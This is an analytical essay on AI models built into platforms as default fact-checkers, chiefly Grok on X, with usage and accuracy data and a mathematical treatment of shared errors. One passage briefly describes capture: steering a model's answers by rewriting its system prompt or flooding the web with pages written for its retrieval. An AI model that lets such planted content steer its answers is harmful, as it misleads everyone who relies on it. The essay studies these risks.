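# When one AI model answers for a whole platform: shared errors, capture and plural provision

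## What does it mean for one AI model to answer for a whole platform?

Several of the largest online platforms have built in an AI model that answers factual questions where people read, search and argue. The clearest case is X, formerly Twitter. Suppose someone posts that a city council has voted to close every public library in town. A reader who doubts it replies "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's AI model, posts a public answer below the question. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, put the typical wait at "a matter of seconds". In the spring of 2025, just after Grok arrived on X, the wait was longer, with a median of 2.68 minutes according to Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) in *Asking Grok*.

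In a fact-check request, a user asks the model whether a post or claim is true. Indicator reports that Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months on the platform.

The reader in this example used Grok because it was already there, not because they had compared fact-checkers and picked it. A default answerer is an AI model that a platform builds in, so that users' questions go to it unless they seek another. Any source makes mistakes, and a default answerer can be better or worse than the sources people used before. It is harder to say whether having very many people rely on the same one is risky in itself, apart from how often it errs. Epistemic concentration is the degree to which a population's beliefs about facts depend on one source or very few.

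### How the answer is made

The answer about the libraries comes out of a chain of steps, and different people have their hands on different parts of it.

The process starts with training, long before a user asks a question. A developer trains a large neural network to predict the next piece of text on an enormous body of writing, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The result is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, which hold the model's general knowledge and habits of judgement. Training takes weeks or months and a great deal of money, and only the developer controls it. The weights contain no information about events after training, such as a council vote held last night.

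The operator then gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it reads before the user's question. These instructions are written in ordinary language and can set the length and tone of replies, but they can also tell the model which kinds of source to distrust or how to handle a disputed political topic. An employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, much faster than retraining the model, and the new wording then applies to everyone who asks. Grok's instructions changed several times in 2025, and users quickly noticed the results.

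The model also needs the question and its context. A user who replies "Is this true?" to a post hasn't stated the claim, so the platform's software has to pass along the post and perhaps more of the thread. The user controls the wording of the question and the post's author controls the claim, but the platform decides how much of the surrounding conversation the model receives.

To answer questions about anything recent, the system relies on retrieval, which means searching the web or the platform and basing the answer on what it finds. The software turns the question into search queries, ranks the results and adds extracts to the text that the model reads. Grok draws on live discussion on X, as Bobek and colleagues note, so the evidence it finds about a rumour may include other people repeating it. The operator decides where to search and how to rank the results, but anyone who can publish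 a page or a post might get the model to read it, which makes retrieval the easiest step for outsiders to influence.

Finally, the model writes its reply a small piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece. Two people who ask the same thing may therefore get different wordings and, in a close case, different verdicts. The platform decides where the reply appears and who may ask for one. It can also require the model to show its sources. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence, so readers could not retrace how Grok had reached most of its answers.

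On X, one company controls nearly every part of this chain. X became part of xAI, which develops Grok, and SpaceX then acquired xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX now owns both the social network and the model (Fortune, 2026). Google and Meta also each own both the platform and the model that answers on it. These companies mainly lack direct control over what users ask and what other people publish.

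### Three deployments

Grok's answers on X are public in principle, but most sit deep in reply threads, and Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply got only 44 views. In the prospectus for its share offering, SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok as of March 2026. About 117 million of them (around 21%) used Grok's AI features, a share that Social Media Today treated as low. Grok is the default on X mostly because users can call it from the reply box without leaving the argument. Price also helps, though less than it did, because X now limits the replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. Exclusion of rivals plays little part, since the AI search company Perplexity also runs a bot that answers questions on X.

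By contrast, when a user asks Meta AI something in a private chat on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, nobody else sees the answer. More than a billion people used Meta AI each month across Meta's apps by October 2025, according to a summary of the company's earnings call by the financial site TipRanks. In July 2026, Meta called WhatsApp the leading place where people use the assistant and reported that daily users had risen 60% since it rebuilt the product around a new model (Meta, 2026). It had also launched an incognito mode for conversations that Meta itself cannot see. This protects users' privacy but also prevents outsiders from checking the model's answers.

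Meta's AI reaches people mainly by being placed in apps they already use, which works better in some countries than others. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that WhatsApp has over 3 billion users and gives them a convenient way to reach Meta's AI. He added that Meta needs a separate app in the United States, where most people stay with the messaging app that came with their phone, according to Aaj English TV's *WhatsApp surpasses 3b users, says Meta CEO*. Meta also barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface under terms that took effect in January 2026, and European competition authorities took up the matter.

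When someone searches Google, an AI-written summary called an AI Overview may appear above the ordinary results without the person asking for it. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, reported in his speech *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, had over 1 billion. This default builds on people's decades-old habit of looking things up on Google, where the summary is the first thing they see. The summary is also becoming harder to treat as an extra. Google combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience in mid-2026, and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes both as merging with traditional search into a single product.

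These totals come from the companies themselves and count different things. A monthly user of AI Overviews may only have scrolled past a summary while looking for a shop's opening hours. Grok's 117 million includes people who used its AI features for something other than checking a claim. The three figures are best read as measures of how many people each company could reach with a given answer. They don't show how many people asked whether something was true, or how many believed the answer.

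### What the models partly replace

People used to do some of this checking. From 2016 Meta paid independent fact-checking organisations to review posts on Facebook and later Instagram. In 2025 it ended that programme in the United States and replaced it with a system modelled on X's Community Notes, where users write and rate short notes on posts, and a note appears publicly only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta did not give the fact-checkers' job to Meta AI, but it removed one of the places where American users might have seen a professional fact-checker's verdict, in the same years that it was putting an AI model within easy reach. At Google, the summary does part of the work readers did themselves when they opened several links and compared them.

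### Three risks that an accuracy score leaves out

Sharing one model creates risks that are separate from how often its answers are wrong, and a good accuracy score does not rule them out. Frequent errors are the most obvious worry about any of these models, and they matter a great deal, but they would matter just as much if every user had a different model.

One risk is that everybody makes the same mistake. Imagine that 1,000 people wonder about the library story. If each asks a separate adviser who is right nine times in ten, and the advisers err independently, about 100 people are misled and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 ask one model that is also right nine times in ten, and it gives them all the same verdict, then usually nobody is misled, but one time in ten everybody is. The average number of misled people is 100 either way, but when the single model is wrong, nobody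 in the group is left who would notice. Where the model answers probably matters too, since passers-by can object to a wrong answer in a public thread but not in a WhatsApp chat.

Capture is a different problem, in which an owner, a government or an outside group steers the model's answers for its own ends. A model could get 98 questions in 100 right, and so score very well on a broad test of accuracy, but still mislead on the two its owner cares about, such as the conduct of the owner's other companies or a close election. Changing an existing model's system prompt can be enough to capture it. An outside group might do so through retrieval, by flooding the web with pages written for the model to find.

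The last risk develops more slowly. If people stop using other sources, those sources may decline, leaving users with less to check the model against and the model with less to retrieve. There are early signs of this on X. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity from its trend in the three months before Grok's launch and compared the projection with what followed. Indicator reports that the numbers of contributors, note requests, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. This evidence is only suggestive, because anything else that changed on X in those months could also have contributed to the gap. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users called Grok under a post and whether that post later received a helpful note. That counts against the idea that Grok's answers discourage people from writing notes on the same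 posts, though contributors could still be gradually leaving the programme as a whole.

For the web at large, the dispute is about traffic. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports criticism that Google uses its AI answers to hold on to traffic. Google replies in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. But the figure has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether websites get more visitors than they would have had without the AI features, or far fewer.

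### The case for one shared source

A default answerer should be compared with what doubting readers would realistically have had without it, not with an imaginary public that checks five independent sources before believing anything. On X, the alternative was often no answer at all. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. About 84% never received a Community Note of any kind, and only 3.3% had one publicly displayed. Grok was also much faster than Community Notes. Among the posts in Bobek and colleagues' data that got a helpful note, the median delay from post to note was 21 hours.

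Unlike Community Notes, Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which is a large part of what people want. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Someone who wrongly disbelieves an accurate report is also misinformed. X's rules do not allow a note confirming a post to appear on it, but contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. Professional fact-checkers do publish confirmations, though not many. Wack and Warren cite earlier research in which "true" or "mostly true" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's.

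Just over half of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected were in languages other than English, whereas Community Notes leans towards English. For someone who cannot pay for a newspaper, or whose language has few fact-checkers, a free AI answer in their own language may be the only check available.

Even the sameness has some advantages. Two people arguing under a post may get further if they start from the same account of the facts. When someone finds an error in a shared model, its developer can correct it for everyone, which nobody can do for a rumour that has spread through a thousand separate conversations.

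The model is faster than the baseline and covers more. But giving thirty answers for every displayed note is a gain only if most of them are right, and the 51.4% figure relies on Grok's own judgement of what was true.

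## How much do users rely on these models, and how often are they right?

Most of the evidence on how people use a platform's default AI model to check claims comes from X, where outsiders can count the requests and read the replies. It may not apply to Meta AI or Google's summaries.

### How many people ask

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?*, for which Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that users sent to Grok or Perplexity's bot on X between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The latest version, from September 2026, is retitled *Fact-checking using AI* and counts 1,555,275, as Wack and Warren report.

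Bobek and colleagues drew a random sample from all of Grok's replies on X between 7 March 2025, when it arrived there, and 28 May, and paired each reply with the post that had prompted it. A language model then sorted the 169,137 exchanges by purpose. Fact-checks made up 17.8%, compared with 36.6% for general requests for information, 12.5% for debate and 9.9% for humour. The share of fact-checks is more than double the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, but the two teams defined a fact-check differently, and Bobek and colleagues included every language.

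Wack and Warren have more recent data, from a random tenth of the replies in January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained one of four English phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which scales up to about 480,000 in two months, or 8,000 a day. Indicator reports 447,083 direct requests of this kind from March to September 2025, so the monthly pace seems to have roughly tripled, although the two searches may not have covered exactly the same wordings. Some users tag the bot just to mock the person who posted, and when Wack and Warren had a model judge whether each request was sincere, it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

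Use rises sharply during wars. DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, found in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) that Grok published about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish over four days at the start of the June 2025 conflict. Nearly 130,000 of them concerned the conflict, and nearly half of those, some 60,000, dealt with misinformation and verification.

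The best-known evidence that individual use is light is Bobek and colleagues' finding that 76.8% of users in their data prompted Grok only once, while 1.46% did so five times or more. The first figure probably overstates one-time use, because they had a sample of exchanges, not each user's full history. If 1.67 million requests were 7.6% of the total, the two bots handled about 22 million interactions in eight months, and the sample included roughly one in fifty of those from its period. Someone who had asked Grok ten questions would then have had an 18% chance of appearing in the data, and if they did appear, they would have looked like a one-time user more than nine times in ten. The sample also covers Grok's first three months on X, when many people were trying it out. So the data can't show whether people who like Grok's answers come to depend on them.

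### Who asks, and whether the answers change minds

People often bring Grok into an argument as a referee. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected over a million posts from 182,707 conversations that involved Grok between March and October 2025, and sorted the conversations by topic. The ten most common topics included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, Turkish-Kurdish relations and vaccine safety. Many of the questions had no factual answer. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked Peter Obi by a "narrow edge". Accuracy scores don't cover answers like this, and people who get used to asking Grok whether a quotation is real may well start asking it such questions too.

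Other users seldom respond to Grok's answers, even though they could publicly object to them. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than human posts in the same conversation. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply got no response of any kind. A small number of replies under popular posts seem to get most of the attention. Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes in Migliarini and colleagues' data, while the median reply in the other sample had none, although the two samples differ.

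*@Grok Is This True?* found that people who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. Both groups mostly questioned posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Republicans were therefore using a bot that often rated their own side's posts inaccurate, which is some evidence that they didn't choose it just to hear agreement. The partisan split also slightly limits epistemic concentration, because X's users don't all ask the same model.

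The same version of the paper includes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, which tested whether reading an AI fact-check changes what people believe. It made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they learned that the verdict came from Grok, but not when they learned that it came from Perplexity. Knowing a model's owner or reputation seems to make some people discount what it tells them.

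*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from an earlier experiment, in which people saw political headlines along with a model's verdicts. The model was good at spotting false headlines, but its verdicts did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones overall. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Together, the two experiments suggest that people follow these verdicts to a meaningful degree whether or not they are right, so the net effect depends on how often the model is right about the particular things people ask.

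### Agreement with fact-checkers is a weak yardstick

Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts users had asked about, and compared their ratings with the bots'. The result changed between versions.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% (the bot on X) | 57.9% (Grok-3) |
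| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Grok fell clearly short of the professionals in the earlier version but almost matched them in the later one. The bigger sample deserves more weight, but it is still small. With 188 posts, sampling error alone could move the 57.9% by about seven points in either direction, so the remaining 1.4-point gap means very little. The model may also matter, since in the earlier version Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers queried it through its developer interface than when the bot replied on X.

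Even a model that was always right would fall well short of 100% agreement with fact-checkers, who agree with each other only 59.3% of the time. Suppose that every post is either true or false, and that each fact-checker judges correctly with the same probability *p* and errs independently of the others. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For this to equal 59.3%, *p* must be about 0.72. A model that was always right would then match a given fact-checker only when the fact-checker was also right, or about 72% of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that matches fact-checkers 57.9% of the time is right on about 68% of posts, compared with 72% for the fact-checkers.

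Those figures only illustrate the ceiling, because real verdicts include "misleading" and "partly true". Two careful people can agree on every fact in a post and still choose different labels, so some of the disagreement doesn't come from mistakes.

Agreement with fact-checkers can also overstate a model's accuracy. If Grok and the fact-checkers all relied on the same mistaken news report, they would agree and all be wrong. Because Grok searches the web, it may also find a published fact-check of the claim and repeat it. That is useful to the person asking, but it is weak evidence of how Grok would do on a claim that no professional had checked yet. A stricter test would use only posts on which all the fact-checkers agreed, with the model answering before anyone published a verdict.

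Comparing one model with another has similar problems. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. They differed less sharply on the remaining third or so. Agreement looked much higher when Wack and Warren had Perplexity re-judge a sample of posts from early 2026. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But most of the improvement comes from leaving out the in-between cases. With those cases also left out of the earlier data, the two models agreed at most 79% of the time.

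Grok judged 51.4% of the doubted posts to be true. Using Perplexity's judgements instead gives 50.2%, so the overall share is probably about right, at least if the two models aren't making the same mistakes. But the two figures are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out, which doesn't help a user who asked about one post. If Perplexity was right whenever the two differed, about one in six of Grok's "true" verdicts and one in five of its "false" verdicts were wrong.

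### Breaking news is where they do worst

*Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 11 March 2026) lists three recent events about which Grok had confidently spread false information: the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and the US strikes on Iran. X's own head of product had taken to correcting it in public. Mantzarlis still read the research as showing that Grok may be "more right than wrong at scale". Grok can be right more often than not and still make these errors, because fast-moving events are harder to get right than the average question.

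DFRLab's June 2025 study examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, presented as Tel Aviv's. The person who posted the video challenged doubters to ask Grok about it, and it got over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times and it replied 312 times, sometimes contradicting itself within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Other replies placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, some based on lettering that wasn't in the video. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance, and its answers improved, though a few still called the footage real.

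For a second fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok found accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that Iran had struck the city. None of them mentioned this footage, but Grok treated them as evidence that the video showed the attack. Retrieval makes this mistake easy, because a good fake usually depicts something that reliable outlets are reporting at that moment.

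The airport case also shows that a shared source doesn't necessarily mislead everyone who consults it. Grok misled about a third of the people who asked about the video, more or less at random. Others in the same thread had the right answer, and someone who doubted their own reply could scroll down and find a different one. A more consistent model would remove that disagreement, whether its answer was right or wrong.

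Evidence from 2026 is more telling than evidence from 2025, when the models were weaker. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models a neutral question about each claim it was checking, both just before and after it published its own article. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Grok was wrong in 23 of the 33 earlier cases and ChatGPT in nine. Grok said an AI-generated image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire was real, and it mistook a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. In 17 of the cases at least two models were wrong, though not always in the same way, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistake.

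Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that Google's consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The retest is weaker evidence because it came after Full Fact had contacted Google and, for many of the claims, after the debunking articles were online. But the point about old models is fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to the previous generation. OpenAI also pointed out that ordinary ChatGPT users don't see the developer interface, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. X didn't respond.

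Full Fact's results also can't give an error rate, because it published the number of errors but not the number of questions. The questions weren't typical. About 27 of the 33 errors before publication involved a picture or a video, whereas in Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of the answered requests were mainly about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8% were about whether a stated claim was true. Full Fact's list shows that current systems still fail on fake and mislabelled footage, but not that they fail as often on the questions most people ask.

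### What checked evidence changes

In both sets of tests, the answers got better once a human had published a correction. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured that effect directly in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. The Stanford-led team gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to match PolitiFact's rating on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

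They scored the models by macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. The F1 score for each label is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the claims given that label by the model that really had it, and recall (*R*) is the share of the claims with that label that the model found. Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for the six labels, so a model can't do well by getting only the common ones right.

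Without outside sources, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but slightly lowered the scores of Google's models, apparently because they rarely found a useful source. The researchers also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the six that best matched the claim, which raised scores by an average of 233%. The best models in the wider set of tests reached about 0.90.

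The task was easier than this result suggests, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six in 98% of cases, so the models mainly had to pick it out and copy the label. The experiment does show that these models could use a checked answer when given one, and that finding the answer was the hard part. Even with ordinary web search, GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses, so much of its improvement probably came from looking up the published verdict.

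The low scores again measure agreement with one organisation's labels, and the choice between "False" and "Pants on Fire" is as much a matter of house style as of fact. In earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false, but no more than 47% of any one category on the full scale. All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced them. I would not use a score of 0.3 to judge the accuracy of today's models.

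Newer models still depend on published checks, however. All the models that were wrong about a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window corrected their answers once Full Fact's article about it was online. But two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok dropped a made-up quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

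During the 2026 war in Iran, Grok relied heavily on Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok's mentions of the service went from three on 27 February to 147 the next day, when the war began, and reached 560 in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April. A small newsroom's work thus reached readers in languages it doesn't publish in. Many of these mentions concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab. Some posts claimed that footage of the dead came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key videos to the school, and Grok passed that finding on to people who had been told the footage was fake. ASL19, which runs Factnameh, looked only at replies that mentioned the service, so its figures don't measure how often Grok was right about the war.

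Community Notes often appear too late to inform Grok's answers. Of the 968 doubted posts in Wack and Warren's sample that eventually displayed a note, only 55 did so before someone first asked Grok, and the median note came 7.3 hours after that first question. People who ask early, while a rumour is spreading fastest, therefore tend to get an answer that no human check has informed. The arrangement also relies on people continuing to do the checking, which isn't assured. Community Notes activity fell after Grok arrived, and AI systems already write some of the notes. Fact-checkers can also keep their work from AI models, sometimes by accident, by blocking AI companies' web crawlers. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

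### Is any model a population's default fact-checker yet?

X's users as a whole do not rely heavily on Grok's replies. Wack and Warren's sample implies about 240,000 English-language requests a month, while Grok's AI features have 117 million monthly users. Even if every request came from a different person, only about 0.2% of those users would have made one. Counting other languages and wordings would raise the number of requests, but even ten times as many would bring the share to only about 2%. Some people also read answers they didn't ask for, though the typical reply has only a few dozen viewers.

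Surveys of the wider public give a similar impression. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2026 surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that 10% use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports national figures ranging from 14% in South Korea to 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain. Only a fifth of people worldwide trust chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trust the news in general. The users also mostly have other sources. A speaker on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* said they are concentrated among strong news lovers, because asking a chatbot a question takes some effort. Such people are likely to notice when an answer conflicts with something they have read elsewhere.

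Google's AI Overviews are the most likely exception, because using them takes no effort. They reach people who don't think of themselves as asking an AI model whether something is true, and who may not report it in a survey about chatbots. If any system already works as a default fact-checker for whole countries, it is probably this one. But nobody has published a request-by-request record for Google like the one for Grok.

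For now, I think heavy reliance on one model occurs at particular moments more than across whole populations. On an ordinary day, few people ask Grok for a fact-check, and their questions are scattered over thousands of posts. In the first hours of a war, tens of thousands of people ask it about the same events, often before any journalist or note-writer has established what happened.

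## Why does it matter that everyone gets the same wrong answer?

In a larger version of the library example, a million users want to know the truth about the same 100 contested claims. If each user consults a separate, independent source that is right 90% of the time, then on each claim about 100,000 users get the wrong answer. If they all consult one equally accurate model that gives everyone the same verdict, they are all right about 90 claims and all wrong about the other 10. Either way, the population ends up with 10 million mistaken beliefs, an average of 10 per user.

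Whether it matters how the mistakes are spread depends on what they lead people to do, and on whether people compare answers.

### When harm depends on how many people are wrong together

If each mistake hurts only the person who makes it, sharing a source doesn't change the total harm. Suppose the claims are health scares about ordinary medicines, and everyone who wrongly believes one throws away a packet. People waste 10 million packets whether they use separate sources or the shared model.

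A bank run is different, because the harm rises faster than the number of people who are wrong. Suppose a false rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank can repay only a fifth of its depositors at once. If 10% believe the rumour and withdraw their money, the bank can pay them and survive. If everyone believes it, the bank runs out of cash and fails. Over 100 such rumours, separate sources would cause no failures and the shared model would cause 10. Even a depositor who knows the rumour is false has good reason to withdraw after seeing everyone else do so.

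Votes can work the same way. Suppose 60% of a town supports a library tax, and a false claim about its cost turns every supporter who believes it into an opponent. If supporters use separate sources and a tenth of them believe the claim, the tax still passes with 54%. If they all rely on one model that gets the cost wrong, they all switch and the tax fails.

But scattered mistakes can also do more damage than a shared one. If the tax starts with 52% support, losing a tenth of its supporters leaves it with 46.8%. Separate sources would then reverse all 100 such votes, while the shared model would reverse only 10. The same applies to health scares about a vaccine that prevents outbreaks only if 95% of people take it. If 10% refuse it after every scare, the town is open to an outbreak each time. With the shared model, 90 of the 100 scares have no effect, although the other 10 could lead to much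 larger outbreaks.

In these examples, the shared model is more dangerous when it takes more than 10% of people to cause the harm, and safer when it takes fewer. The close vote example also assumes that every mistake pushes voters in the same direction. Scattered mistakes often push both ways and partly cancel out, which a single shared mistake can't do.

### When people correct one another

Now suppose users form groups of three, compare answers and go with the majority. With separate sources, a group gets a claim wrong only if at least two members started out wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, so the number of mistaken beliefs falls from 10 million to 2.8 million. With the shared model, all three members bring the same answer, so comparing answers doesn't correct any mistakes.

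In real conversations, a confident person who is wrong can persuade the others, and comparing answers takes some effort. Still, the calculation shows what a population can lose by sharing a source, even when that source is as accurate as the ones it replaced.

Real models don't always give everyone the same answer, as Grok's replies about the Tel Aviv airport video showed, but asking again helps with only some errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) separate errors that come from random choices inside a learning system from errors that come from its data. Running the system again can fix the first kind, but if the data contain no examples of some rare group, every model trained on them may fail on that group. Something similar probably applies to fact-checking. A second attempt may correct a misreading of a good news report. But if no reporter has yet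 found out what happened, neither a second attempt nor a rival model that searches the same web has anything better to draw on.

### What a more accurate shared model changes

Now raise the shared model's accuracy to 97% and leave the separate sources at 90%.

| Over 100 claims | Separate sources, 90% right | One model, 90% right | One model, 97% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken beliefs, if nobody compares answers | 10 million | 10 million | 3 million |
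| Mistaken beliefs, if groups of three go with the majority | 2.8 million | 10 million | 3 million |
| Claims on which more than 20% of users are wrong, if nobody compares answers | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Claims on which more than 5% of users are wrong, if nobody compares answers | 100 | 10 | 3 |

The average user is wrong about three claims instead of ten, without consulting anyone. Users of the separate sources would each have to discuss every claim with two other people to do slightly better.

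The model still misleads all million users on the remaining three claims. Greater accuracy makes these failures less frequent without making each one smaller, so three of the 100 banks still fail, compared with none under separate sources. It may also make the failures harder to notice, since people who have seen a model get 97 answers right have little reason to check the next one. The errors may not be random either. If the model is least accurate in the first hours of a war or a bank panic, its few errors will come when a shared mistake does the most harm.

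### Condorcet's theorem and the need for independence

The groups of three are a small case of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each voter, independently of the others, has the same probability *p* of being right, where *p* is greater than one half. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

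If 11 independent sources are each right 70% of the time, there is about a 92% chance that a majority of them, meaning at least six, will be right. With three such sources the chance is 78%, and it would take 21 to match a single model that is right 97% of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because the same things have influenced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared distractions such as noise or heat. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another but doesn't remove these shared influences. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that courtroom jurors normally share such an influence,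 since they all judge from one body of evidence.

A crowd that relies on shared evidence can still do better than its members, but a very large group is only "as good as the facts" it has to go on, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase. Suppose that a model is right on 90% of claims, and that each user independently accepts its answer 80% of the time and otherwise believes the opposite. Each user is then right 74% of the time. The majority of a million users is right almost exactly 90% of the time, and adding another million would not help, because the majority already sides with the model nearly every time.

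If only some people rely on the model, the majority can still be right when the model is wrong. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability *q* and otherwise uses their own judgement, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, a voter who might copy is right with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. In a large group, the majority will therefore overrule a wrong leader as long as (1 − *q*)*p* is more than one half. If people's own judgement is right 70% of the time, this holds until about 29% of them copy the leader. If it is right 90% of the time, the threshold rises to about 44%.

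So in a large population, the majority's protection holds until reliance on a default answerer reaches a certain level, and then fails quite suddenly. The share of X's users who send Grok fact-check requests is far below either threshold, though reliance could be much higher among people following a particular breaking story. The thresholds also assume that people who don't copy the model judge independently. If they all read the same few websites, fewer people copying the model would be enough to tip the majority.

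### How many sources is it really?

Most real sources are only partly independent. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number of sources.

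The usual formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average jumps around from question to question. Score each source 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. If there are *n* sources, each score has variance *v*, and the average correlation between pairs of scores is *r*, then the variance of their average is (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Fully independent sources would have a variance of *v* divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

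effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 11 sources and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 11/6, or about 1.8. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI models, at least on some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.56 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that judged which of two answers was better.

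The formula is exact for the variance of an average, but it is only a guide to how often a majority vote will be right. Suppose 11 sources are each right 70% of the time and have a correlation of 0.5. This could happen because all 11 repeat the same outside source on a random half of the questions and judge independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 81% of the time. The correlation would also be 0.5 if each source decided separately, on each question, whether to repeat the outside source, and did so 71% of the time. The effective number would still be 1.8, but the majority would be right only about 70% of the time, hardly better than a single source. The vote does worse in the second case because, on almost every question, enough sources repeat the outside source to decide the result, whereas in the first case all 11 judge independently on half of the questions.

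Hossain and colleagues found that the formula's effective number can rise when it should fall. They altered a set of test questions so that the errors were concentrated among a group of judges with the same bias. The measured correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority's decisions became less reliable. A high effective number is therefore weak reassurance if several sources share a bias on the question at hand.

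### What models of hiring add

Most of the theory about many decision-makers sharing one algorithm concerns employers and lenders. Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. Like plants of the same crop, decision-makers that share a design also share its weaknesses. The usual worry is that a sudden shock will make them fail together. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, for example, wrote that lenders' converging methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

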